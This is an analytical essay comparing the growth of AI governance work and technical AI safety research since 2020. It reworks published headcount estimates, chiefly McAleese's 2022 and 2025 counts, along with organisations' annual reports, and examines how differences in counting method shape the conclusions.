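# The growth of AI governance capacity compared with technical AI safety research since 2020

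## What is being compared and how it has been counted

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to and including human extinction. It was tiny in 2020 and has since grown in both technical research on AI systems and governance work on the laws, institutions and policies that constrain the people who build and use AI. Observers disagree about whether governance work has kept pace with technical research. The answer would help funders, training programmes and people choosing a career judge where one more person would do the most good. It is hard to get because no statistical agency counts either group, and most of the available figures come from individuals who compiled them by hand and posted them on internet forums.

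### The two kinds of work

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to find out when they do not. A researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, might work on interpretability, tracing how a model's internal computations produce its answers. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests new models, might measure whether they can carry out dangerous tasks without help. The field also includes alignment research, such as a doctoral student's work on training methods that make a model less likely to deceive its users.

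AI governance work covers research, advice, advocacy and public administration concerned with the rules and institutions that constrain AI developers and users. The people who do it include officials at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's AI law. They also include researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British institute, who propose how governments might regulate the largest models, and campaigners at Pause AI, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful systems.

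The main headcounts give totals for "non-technical AI safety", which combines governance and policy with advocacy, forecasting and strategy. A forecaster at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing power and AI progress, therefore counts as non-technical, although few people would call that job governance. Some organisations appear in both categories. The most recent count lists 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as technical and 25 as non-technical.

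Governance capacity includes the people, skills, money and legal authority available for governance work, so it is broader than headcount. A regulator with ten lawyers and the power to fine a company may constrain that company more than fifty analysts with no powers. Headcount gets most of the attention because it is the only measure that exists in roughly the same form for both governance work and technical safety research.

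The headcounts use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one full-time person, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on AI safety count as one FTE. The unit matters a good deal for governance because many people at universities and think tanks spend only part of their week on AI safety, and whoever is counting has to guess how much.

### Levels and growth rates

"Governance is behind" can mean that fewer people work on governance than on technical research, or that the number of people working on governance grows by a smaller percentage each year. The first meaning compares levels and the second compares growth rates, and either can be true without the other.

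The annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would turn the starting figure into the final one:

annual growth rate = (final ÷ initial)^(1/years) − 1

Suppose a field goes from 100 people to 200 in three years. The final figure is twice the initial one, the cube root of 2 is about 1.26, and so the field grew by 26 per cent a year. (Dividing the 100 per cent increase by three would give 33 per cent, which is too high, because each year's growth builds on the growth of the years before.)

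A field can grow at a faster percentage rate than another and still fall further behind it in headcount. For example, a field of 300 people might grow by 20 per cent a year while a field of 100 grows by 40 per cent. In the first year the larger field adds 60 people and the smaller one adds 40, so the gap between them widens from 200 to 220. The gap keeps widening for two more years, and the smaller field does not overtake the larger one until the eighth year.

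The formula is also sensitive to its starting figure, particularly when that figure is small. If the field in the first example began with 80 people instead of 100, its growth rate was 36 per cent instead of 26. An error of 20 people is easy to make when people disagree about who belongs in the field, and errors of that size are normal in counts of governance work around 2022.

### The baseline of 2022

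Nearly everything written since early 2023 uses two estimates as its baseline, one from late 2022 and one from the start of 2023. Stephen McAleese, who made the first, defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He left out problems such as biased software or the safety of self-driving cars. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, publication lists, LinkedIn and questions to employees. He used "researcher" loosely, to include engineers and analysts.

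His technical table came to 277 people (range 99 to 558) and his non-technical table to 86 (range 41 to 203). He rounded these to 300 and 100, and people usually quote the rounded figures. Rounding raised the non-technical number by 16 per cent and the technical number by 8, so anyone who measures growth from the rounded figures starts with a governance count that is slightly too high.

McAleese trusted the non-technical figure less, saying that technical research has clearer boundaries and that he had spent more time on it. One reader who reviewed an early version of the non-technical list argued that the count should be about 55 people, mostly because several of the listed institutes did little work on existential risk.

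The 2022 technical total of 277 people includes 80 in an "other" row for independent researchers, graduate students, and participants in training programmes who belonged to none of the listed organisations. The corresponding row in the non-technical table has only 10. McAleese's later count has no such row and mostly leaves these people out, so comparing the two technical totals makes technical research look as if it grew more slowly than it did. Without that row, the 2022 technical total is 197.

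The other baseline comes from 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, Benjamin Hilton (2023) put the field at about 400 people, three quarters in technical research and the rest in strategy, governance research and advocacy. He thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000.

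He counted only people already doing the work, not those still training for it. He also excluded engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose, and work on other AI harms that might reduce existential risk indirectly. He separately estimated that around 800 people work in supporting roles, such as operations, but this figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

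Hilton based the estimate on three sources. He used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, to estimate the relevant staff at each organisation. He also adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science, and added a similar allowance for other academic disciplines. Finally, he used McAleese's 2022 count but moved a few organisations between categories.

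| Input | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Technical FTEs per governance FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 1.3 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 5.8 |
| McAleese 2022, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 2.9 |

Hilton combined the three estimates by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. One very large input raises a geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average, which here would have given 348 technical researchers. The bottom row of the table applies this method to the three means, and the results are close to Hilton's published summary. For the intervals, he assumed that each estimate followed a roughly lognormal distribution. This suits a quantity that cannot be negative but might easily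 be double the best guess, because a lognormal distribution stays above zero and has a long tail on the high side.

The last column shows that technical researchers outnumbered governance people by a third, by more than three to one, or by nearly six to one, depending on the input. The familiar ratio of three to one is a compromise between these differing estimates. Hilton's result does not independently confirm McAleese's, because McAleese's count is one of its three inputs.

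Revisions to such estimates can be mistaken for growth. Until 19 December 2022, the 80,000 Hours website gave a total of 300 people, about two thirds of them technical. It then gave 400, three quarters of them technical. Hilton warned readers that the change reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. Comparing the two estimates as a time series would wrongly suggest that technical research grew from about 200 people to 300 overnight while governance stayed at about 100.

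He spent about two days on the new figure and thought more time would be wasted. He wanted to show that the field was neglected, and it was neglected whether it had 300 people or 400. The estimate is good enough for that, but measuring growth requires much more precision than he was aiming for.

### The count of September 2025

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, repeated the exercise with much longer lists. Most later discussion relies on this count.

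McAleese looked for organisations with ordinary web searches and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also shared data on organisations. McAleese then checked each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn entries and published output, and made what he described as an intuitive guess at the number of safety staff. For large AI companies, where safety staff are a small part of the whole, he worked from their safety research agendas and publications. For institutes with broad interests, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety, and he acknowledged that some of his guesses might be too high.

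The result was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, 1,100 in all. The largest technical entries are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40. The largest non-technical ones are the European AI Office with 50 and GovAI with 40. McAleese also searched Google Scholar for researchers who tag their profiles "AI governance". He had found 45 in 2022 and now found more than 300. Researchers choose their own tags, so part of the rise may come from people relabeling work they were already doing.

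For the years before 2025, McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 staff number in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety researchers in the 2025 table, so it is also counted as having 30 in 2010, when it was a new start-up. The 2022 count had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its size at the time. A reader on the forum LessWrong who had been around in 2015 objected that the new total for that year, about 50, was too high, and guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed and blamed the fixed staff numbers.

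The shortcut distorts later years as well as early ones, because the total can rise only when someone founds a new organisation, and hiring at an existing one is not counted. McAleese put GovAI at 10 researchers in 2022 and 40 in 2025, but the history drawn from the 2025 table gives it 40 people in every year from 2018. Anthropic's safety researchers went from 15 to 40 between the two counts and likewise show no growth in the later series. New organisations are counted at their full 2025 size from their first year, so the European AI Office enters in 2024 with all 50 of its people. As a result, a field that expands by founding organisations appears to grow faster than one that expands by hiring at existing organisations, even if both add the same number of people.

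This leaves two different figures for the same year. The non-technical organisations in the 2025 table that existed by 2022 have a total of 294 FTEs, more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted at the time. For technical organisations, the totals are about 400 and 277. Part of the difference arises because the higher totals apply the 2025 table's staff numbers to 2022. The rest comes from organisations that the 2022 list missed. For example, it omits the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the social effects of AI. They were founded in 2018 and 2017, and the new table gives each 15 FTEs. How quickly governance appears to have grown since 2022 depends heavily on which starting figure a writer uses.

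Another reader noticed that the revision had raised McAleese's figures for past years. The reader took this to mean that McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, so the present total is probably also too low, by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that part of the increase came from the change in method. Both surely contributed, but the published figures do not show how much each did.

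The count has two versions, one on LessWrong and one on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do good as efficiently as possible. The Forum text gives 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. The LessWrong text gives 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs.

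The technical totals differ because the Effective Altruism Forum table twice lists Apart Research, a non-profit known for its AI safety hackathons, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader pointed this out on LessWrong, and the table there now has a single entry of 30. The rows of the Effective Altruism Forum table add up to 649, four more than its printed total, and removing the 20 surplus people at Apart Research gives the LessWrong figure of 629. The non-technical difference is harder to trace, because the LessWrong table still lists the old 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, without the four additions. The calculations in later sections therefore use the Effective Altruism Forum tables, which give a name, founding year and staff number for every organisation behind the non-technical total. The two versions differ by about 2 or 3 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in the guesses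 themselves.

### Figures from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full exercise in 2026. Newer numbers circulate, but they either go back to McAleese or measure something else.

80,000 Hours' guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, in its 2026 text, puts the number of people who do research on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. Control here means safeguards that prevent disaster even if a system turns out to have the wrong aims. The guide's supporting note reaches this figure by adding McAleese's counts of 600 technical and 500 non-technical people. The 1,000 therefore contains no new information about 2026 and does not show a rise from the 600 technical researchers of 2025. Nearly half of the people behind it work in governance, advocacy and similar areas. According to the same guide, only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to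 concentrate political power, a problem that falls largely to governance.

Parmy Olson (2026) made a new count of safety staff at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. The total was reportedly 373 people, or 3.4 per cent of staff. The count covers only companies and does not separate alignment research from policy work or routine content moderation, so it cannot extend either of McAleese's series by a year. It does suggest how widely estimates can differ, since McAleese had put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at a combined 85 technical FTEs.

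### The views in dispute

People interpret the same few headcounts in three ways. Some observers hold that governance is growing more slowly than technical research, and that it did so even in the three years before the 2025 count. Others hold that governance has caught up, or nearly caught up, because non-technical work rose from a quarter of McAleese's total in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2025. Others think the totals matter less than which governance jobs go unfilled, especially those that require political experience or a strong knowledge of both the technology and the policy.

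## The view that governance is growing more slowly

The plainest statement of this view is a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The commenter thought work on making AI more capable was growing fastest, at perhaps 30 to 40 per cent a year, followed by technical safety research, at the 21 to 24 per cent McAleese had estimated. Governance seemed to the commenter to be growing more slowly still, "even in the last 3 years", but the comment gave no rate for it.

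The evidence on capabilities came from 80,000 Hours' guide *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, or nearly 80 per cent a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled in size over the same period, and the number of machine learning papers published each year roughly doubled every two years. Tripling in four years is 32 per cent a year and doubling every two years is 41 per cent, which is presumably how the commenter arrived at 30 to 40. The headcounts are loose measures because they include everyone a company employs, and 80,000 Hours warns that it is hard to separate the people who advance AI capabilities from those who sell the product or do other research.

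In McAleese's tables, technical safety research grew 23 per cent a year and non-technical work grew 18 per cent over roughly the same period, 2021 to 2025, which matches the commenter's ranking. The gap between the two is much wider if the comparison starts in 2020.

### New organisations since 2020

McAleese published growth curves and a total for 2025, but no list of totals for earlier years. The sums below rebuild those totals from his tables, by adding up the FTEs of the organisations that existed in each year. They drop three technical groups that closed in 2024 and use the corrected entry for Apart Research. (The uncorrected one would raise the technical growth rate by about one percentage point.)

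| Year | Technical FTEs | Change on previous year | Non-technical FTEs | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154 | | 227 | |
| 2021 | 264 | +71% | 253 | +11% |
| 2022 | 386 | +46% | 294 | +16% |
| 2023 | 522 | +35% | 382 | +30% |
| 2024 | 580 | +11% | 478 | +25% |
| 2025 (to September) | 604 | +4% | 489 | +2% |

Over the five years, technical research grew almost fourfold, or 31 per cent a year, while non-technical work slightly more than doubled, or 17 per cent a year. At those rates, technical research doubles about every two and a half years and non-technical work about every four and a half.

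The number of technical organisations also grew faster than the number of non-technical ones, and these counts do not depend on staff estimates. Technical organisations increased from 16 to 66, or 33 per cent a year, and non-technical ones from 19 to 45, or 19 per cent a year. Of the organisations active in 2025, 52 technical and 26 non-technical ones had started since 2020. Counting organisations is a crude measure, though, because the technical table includes university groups of three or four people and two researchers listed individually. A new professor can also start a group more easily than a campaigner can start an institute.

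Governments account for a good part of the non-technical growth. Of the 262 FTEs at non-technical organisations founded after 2020, 85 are at the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without those three, non-technical work grew by only 12 per cent a year, while technical research without the UK institute still grew by 29 per cent. Someone who thinks governance is lagging could fairly say that most of the governance field is growing even more slowly than the headline rate, which a few political decisions in 2023 and 2024 raised.

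The yearly figures support the commenter's claim about the last three years if it refers to the number of people added, but not if it refers to percentage growth. From 2022 to 2025, technical research added 218 people and non-technical work added 195, but non-technical work grew by 18 per cent a year in these tables and technical research by 16. Technical research gained its lead in 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic, Redwood Research, MATS and many smaller groups began. Non-technical work grew fastest in 2023 and 2024.

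### An exponential curve and a straight line

McAleese also fitted curves to his totals from 2010 to 2025, and their shapes seem to support the slower-growth view. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with constant annual growth of 24 per cent for organisations and 21 per cent for FTEs. The FTE rate is well below the 31 per cent calculated above because it also covers the slow years before 2020.

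For non-technical work, he found that a straight line fitted well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the field gets bigger. An ordinary least-squares line through the non-technical totals rises by about 33 FTEs a year, which is 35 per cent of the line's value in 2015, 13 per cent in 2020 and 8 per cent in 2025. If technical research kept growing exponentially and governance kept growing linearly, technical research's lead would grow every year without limit.

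The straight-line fit is weak evidence for this view. It gives a negative number of people for 2010, 2011 and 2012, and about 395 for 2024, when the tables show 478. McAleese himself noted that non-technical growth sped up around 2023. A line can fit sixteen points reasonably well and still miss a change in the last few, which are the ones that matter for judging whether governance is falling behind now.

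The LessWrong version also puts the annual growth of non-technical organisations and FTEs at "approximately 30%", which would make governance the faster-growing field by a wide margin. It attributes this figure to the linear models, but linear growth has no constant percentage rate, so the 30 per cent must describe something other than a constant annual rate.

The 30 per cent figure matches the compound growth rate between the first and last years in the tables, which list one non-technical organisation in 2010, DeepMind, with 10 FTEs. Growing from 10 FTEs to 489 in fifteen years requires 29.6 per cent a year, and growing from one organisation to 45 requires 28.9 per cent. If that is where the figure came from, it depends almost entirely on DeepMind having had ten governance staff in the year it was founded, which is very unlikely. Starting from 20 people instead of 10 would lower the rate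 to 24 per cent. The same calculation for technical research, from 50 FTEs to 604, gives 18 per cent. Neither rate is a good guide to growth since 2020, and the 30 per cent is not comparable with the 21 per cent from the technical curve because they measure different things.

### Hiring at older organisations

The main objection to all of these FTE figures is that, because McAleese kept staff numbers fixed, they miss hiring at older organisations.

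One reason to doubt the table is that its first row shows more people in governance (227) than in technical research (154) in 2020. No estimate from the time shows this. McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), cites a Vox article that put the number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2020 at about 50, a third of the table's figure. The governance figure is surely too high as well.

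GovAI is the largest contributor to the 227, with 40 people. Its core team grew from 7 researchers in 2019 to 9 in 2020, according to its *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2020*. In 2020 it also had 21 affiliates and collaborators, several of whom worked at other organizations, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Most of the growth came in 2024 and 2025, when full-time staff rose from about 20 to 30 by the end of 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and to 40 by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

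Replacing 40 with 9 as GovAI's figure for 2020, and changing nothing else, raises non-technical growth from 17 to 20 per cent a year. This slightly overstates the correction, because the 40 include operations staff and people in visiting posts, while the 9 were researchers. Counting only GovAI's researchers in both years, 9 in 2020 and 17 in 2025, gives 19 per cent.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), another governance organisation, does legal research and advises governments. Its core team grew from 20 to 28 people in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. McAleese's tables omit LawAI, but they would not have counted those eight hires even if they had included it.

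Organisations founded by 2020 held 46 per cent of the non-technical headcount in 2025 and 22 per cent of the technical headcount. Measured in numbers of people, the method therefore probably understates growth in governance more than growth in technical research. If every older organisation had half its present staff in 2020, the tables would miss about 113 hires in governance and about 67 at the technical organisations still active.

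If every older organisation's 2020 staff count were halved, both starting totals would halve, and both fields would have grown twice as much as the tables show. Governance would have grown by 34 per cent a year and technical research by 51 per cent, so technical research would still have grown faster. The ranking would change only if older governance organisations had grown more than about 1.8 times as much as older technical ones.

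McAleese told a reader that it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, much as his 2022 count did. That count had technical research growing by 28 per cent a year since 2000. Applied to the 2025 tables, this model gives about 80 technical and 92 non-technical FTEs in 2020, with technical research then growing by 50 per cent a year and non-technical work by 40 per cent. Technical research also grows faster from 2022 to 2025 in this model, at about 56 per cent a year against 46 per cent, which would support the comment about the last three years.

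This model is more accurate for GovAI, estimating 12 people in 2020, close to the 9 researchers it actually had. But as McAleese pointed out, the model is inaccurate for organisations that grow quickly and then level off, as several of the older technical groups seem to have done. It estimates that OpenAI had about 10 technical safety researchers in 2022, when McAleese counted 20. This error overstates how fast technical research grew.

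A better test is to compare organisations that appear in both of McAleese's counts. Among those founded by 2020, the eleven non-technical (governance) organisations grew from a combined 72 staff in 2022 to 146 in 2025. The six technical organisations that were still active in 2025 went from 90 to 84. On these figures, the ratio of governance to technical staff at older organisations rose by a factor of 2.2, which is more than enough to close the gap.

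Some of this difference comes from McAleese revising his guesses. He raised his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, from 4 people to 25, and someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of the 25 belonged in the count. He cut his estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group at Berkeley, from 25 to 10, and a researcher there put the figure at about 18. Leaving out the Leverhulme Centre and using 18 for the Berkeley group brings the ratio down to 1.7, just short of a tie.

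The sample is small and covers 2022 to 2025 rather than the full five years. But if the other older organisations followed the same pattern, governance has grown nearly as fast as technical research since 2020. Most of the gap between 17 and 31 per cent would then exist because governance hired more at existing organisations, which the tables cannot show.

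## The view that governance has caught up

The case that governance has caught up rests on McAleese's overall totals. Between late 2022 and September 2025, the number of people in technical research grew from 300 to 600, or 26 per cent a year. The number in non-technical work grew from 100 to 500, or 71 per cent a year, which was also the larger absolute increase. The ratio of technical to non-technical people therefore fell from three to one to six to five.

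The result also holds for the unrounded totals, which are 277 and 604 for technical research and 86 and 489 for non-technical work. These give growth of 30 and 78 per cent a year. If both fields had kept growing at the rounded rates, non-technical work would have overtaken technical research around April 2026, but nobody has repeated the count to check.

The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" grew even faster, from 45 to more than 300, or at least 88 per cent a year. Unlike the headcount, this figure does not depend on guesses about which institutes belong in the field or how many of their staff work on AI safety.

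The number of Scholar profiles with the tag is a poor measure of capacity, however. A tag shows that a researcher wants to be known for a subject, but not how much time they spend on it. A professor who writes about hospital algorithms can use the same tag as someone who drafts rules for the largest models, and officials and campaigners seldom need a Scholar profile. In 2022, McAleese compared the 45 profiles with his list of organisations and found only about eight researchers who worked outside those organisations. He published no such check for the 300. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also has no count for a technical tag such as "AI alignment", so the profiles suggest that academic interest in governance grew quickly, but not that it grew faster than interest in technical work.

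### What each count included

The 71 per cent figure is flawed because the two counts cover different things. In 2022, McAleese set out to count researchers, and his non-technical list had 12 named organisations. By 2025 it had 45, including campaign groups and regulators. Groups he classes as advocacy have 79 people in the 2025 table, and European, British and American government bodies have another 85. Together they make up a third of the non-technical total. The 2022 list had no government bodies and only one of the advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute, with four people.

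Some of that is real growth, because the government bodies did not exist in 2022. But the 2022 list left out The Future Society, an advocacy group founded in 2014 that has 18 people in the 2025 table.

Matching the two sets of tables, organisation by organisation, shows where the extra people came from.

| Change between the 2022 and 2025 counts | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
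| Organisations that started after the 2022 count | +238 | +195 |
| Organisations on the 2022 list: change in staff, including closures | +26 | +90 |
| Older organisations that the 2022 list missed | +143 | +128 |
| Loss of the "other" row | −80 | −10 |
| Total change | +327 | +403 |

(The 238 leaves out five people at a Prague research group, which the 2025 table dates to 2023 although it was already on the 2022 list.)

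The 128 people at organisations McAleese missed account for nearly a third of the growth in non-technical work. A few of them may have joined after 2022, but the organisations are not new. McAleese also missed 143 people on the technical side, but the loss of the "other" row offsets more than half of that correction. Changes in coverage therefore added a net 118 people to the non-technical count and 63 to the technical count, which makes governance appear to have gained more ground than it did.

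The increase of 90 people at organisations on the 2022 list should also be treated with caution. Three organisations account for 67 of them: GovAI, the forecasting group Epoch AI, and the Leverhulme Centre. Most of the Leverhulme Centre's increase is probably a revised guess. GovAI's count rose from 10 to 40, but the 2022 figure covers only researchers, while the 2025 figure covers all staff.

### Comparing the same organisations

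The simplest way to hold coverage constant is to use the 2025 tables for both years. In those tables, technical research grew by 16 per cent a year and non-technical work by 18 per cent. Non-technical work made up 43 per cent of the total in 2022 and 45 per cent in 2025. By this measure, governance barely caught up, because it was already close to level in 2022.

That method misses hiring at existing organisations. A compromise is to use McAleese's 2022 staff numbers for the organisations on his 2022 list, and 2025 numbers only for those he missed. This leaves out the "other" rows, which have no counterpart in 2025. The 2022 totals become 340 technical and 204 non-technical people.

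| Method | Technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Growth per year | Non-technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Growth per year | Non-technical share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline totals | 300 to 600 | 26% | 100 to 500 | 71% | 25% to 45% |
| 2022 staff numbers where they exist | 340 to 604 | 21% | 204 to 489 | 34% | 38% to 45% |
| 2025 staff numbers throughout | 386 to 604 | 16% | 294 to 489 | 18% | 43% to 45% |

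Governance grows faster in every row, but its lead ranges from two to 45 percentage points. The middle row is probably the fairest of the three, though its governance rate still includes some growth that did not happen, such as the increases from revising the guess for the Leverhulme Centre and from counting all staff at GovAI instead of only researchers. Leaving out the Leverhulme Centre and counting only GovAI's 17 researchers in 2025 lowers the governance rate from 34 to 30 per cent, which is still well above the 21 per cent for technical safety.

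Governance's small lead in the bottom row would disappear if the 2025 non-technical total were 29 people too high, and McAleese's guess for the European AI Office alone is 50. On the bottom row's method, non-technical work grew by 11 per cent a year without the three government bodies, and technical research grew by 13 per cent without the UK institute. In the middle row, governance still leads without these bodies, at 26 per cent against 18.

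Leaving out the broadest institutes, on the other hand, makes governance appear to grow faster. The Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute have 55 people between them in the 2025 table and the same number in the bottom row for 2022, so they add to the total but not to its growth. Without them, non-technical work grew by 22 per cent a year. If a critic excluded these institutes for doing too little on extreme risks, the governance field would be smaller but growing faster.

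The biggest doubt on the technical side is how many safety researchers the large AI companies employ. One reader of the 2025 post put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated both Google DeepMind and Anthropic because they had been growing so rapidly. Even so, the 2025 total would have to be about 815, or 211 more than the tables show, for technical research to match the 34 per cent in the middle row. Olson's count of 373 safety staff at AI companies is large enough to cover the difference, but it includes policy staff and content moderators, and counting that broadly would also raise the 2022 figure.

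### When the organisations started

The result depends as much on the starting year as on the method, because of when the organisations were founded. With 2025 staff numbers throughout, technical research grew much faster than governance from 2020, but governance grew slightly faster from 2022. From 2023 the governance lead is wider, at 13 per cent a year against 8.

| Founded | Technical organisations | Their FTEs | Non-technical organisations | Their FTEs | Non-technical share of FTEs |
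|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 232 | 6 | 67 | 22% |
| 2023 to September 2025 | 30 | 243 | 20 | 195 | 45% |

Many of the larger technical groups started in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic, Apart Research, MATS and the Berkeley research centre Constellation have 108 people between them in the 2025 table. A comparison that begins in 2020 counts all of these groups as growth, while one that begins at the end of 2022 includes them in the starting figure, so technical research appears to start larger and grow more slowly.

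Most of the new governance organisations came later, after political interest in AI rose suddenly. In 2023 the UK held the first global AI Safety Summit, which 28 countries attended, and set up the first national AI safety institute. The United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union prepared to pass its AI Act. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), policymakers had realised "quite abruptly" that AI could transform society, and governments and companies were struggling to hire or train the experts they needed. Seven non-technical organisations in McAleese's table started in 2023 and eleven in 2024. They include the campaign groups Pause AI and ControlAI and the government bodies.

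New technical organisations also kept forming, but they added about 88 people a year after 2022, down from about 116 a year in 2021 and 2022. The figure for new non-technical organisations doubled, from about 34 a year to 71. Some of the political attention also created technical jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has twice as many people in the technical table as in the non-technical one.

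The ten researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, drop out of the technical table in 2024. The non-technical table lists MIRI as an advocacy group of five starting that year. Switches like this narrow the gap between the fields without bringing anyone new into either.

Both tables list few new organisations for 2025, with 24 people at technical ones and 11 at non-technical ones. When a reader suggested that the technical curve was levelling off, McAleese replied that the data stopped in September. Very new groups are also easy to miss. It is too early to tell from these tables whether the burst of new governance organisations that began in 2023 has ended.

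### Growth inside the institutes

Founding dates do not show how quickly institutes grow. A few policy institutes publish dated staff numbers, which can be used to check McAleese's guesses.

GovAI doubled its full-time staff over 2024 and 2025, growing by about 41 per cent a year. Six more people were due to join in January 2026. The research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, faster than the organisation as a whole. Spending rose faster still, from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025, although some of the 2025 money went on fitting out a new London office.

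Not all of these hires added to what the field could do. GovAI's operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly because GovAI was leaving Effective Ventures, the charity that had hosted it and handled much of its administration. The new staff appear in a headcount as growth in governance, although some of them took over work that Effective Ventures' staff had been doing. GovAI did expect the larger team to let it add up to 30 more people over the following years.

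LawAI grew at about the same pace, by 40 per cent in 2025, and planned to grow by 50 per cent in each of the next two years. That would take it from 28 people to 42 by the end of 2026 and 63 by the end of 2027.

These rates are high, but not obviously higher than those in technical research. Anthropic's safety staff grew by 39 per cent a year between McAleese's two counts. GovAI and LawAI are also unlikely to be typical, since fast-growing institutes have more reason than others to publish their staff numbers.

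Estimates for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, show how hard it can be to tell growth from a change in what someone counts. McAleese estimated that it had 10 relevant people in 2022 and 20 in 2025. But CSET was already large before 2022. It started in 2019 and soon had more people researching AI policy than any other organisation, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Much of its work concerns subjects such as Chinese military procurement, biotechnology and the supply of AI chips. In 2022, McAleese chose 10 after identifying a core group of about five relevant researchers and another 20 to 30 people around them. A reader told him that even 10 was too many. The later figure of 20 could reflect new hires, a shift in CSET's research towards advanced AI, or a more generous guess.

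GovAI's plans for Washington are the most ambitious discussed here. In early 2024 it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in the city and said that it might set up a permanent team there if that went well. On 13 November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced a permanent Washington office and said that it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens "in the coming years". It gave no specific date, and the expansion would need unusually fast growth. GovAI's growth target for its whole research team in 2026 was 25 to 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent a year, a team of five would take almost four years to reach two dozen.

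## The view that the shortage is in particular governance jobs

Even if AI governance has caught up with technical safety research in headcount, it may still lack the kinds of people it needs. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, thinks the field has far too few advocates, meaning people whose main job is to persuade officials or the public. Employers more often report a shortage of people who have worked in government and also understand AI.

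### Researchers and advocates in the United States

Green-Lowe published his count in May 2025 as part of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts urging donors to put more money into political advocacy. He found 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He expected to have made some mistakes but was confident that the true ratio lay between three and four.

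He sorted people by job title, using organisations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations, communications and engagement staff as advocates. He split the time of managers who oversaw both kinds of work, and divided support staff according to each organisation's mix of research and advocacy. He counted some people as half because they seemed to work on AI governance only part of the time.

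The count leaves out government employees, on the grounds that they are not supposed to campaign for particular policies. It also leaves out technical alignment researchers, most students, professors with no tie to a policy institute or advocacy group, and organisations that mainly recruit people, raise money or run conferences. Finally, it excludes people who think AI companies should face no coordination, even voluntary coordination.

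Two other exclusions noticeably affect the ratio. Green-Lowe omitted CAIP's own ten staff because CAIP was short of money and he thought it very likely that they would all soon need jobs in other fields. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, who mostly study trends in AI rather than how to govern it. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0.

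He thought the ratio was probably too low, because many researchers in Britain do work that is useful in Washington, and he knew of no similar group of British advocates who lobby the US government. His example was GovAI, which he credited with 32 research positions. That is about three times the size of GovAI's research team at the start of 2025 and close to its total full-time staff, so he seems to have counted nearly everyone there as a researcher. GovAI is not in the American total, but that total could contain similar errors.

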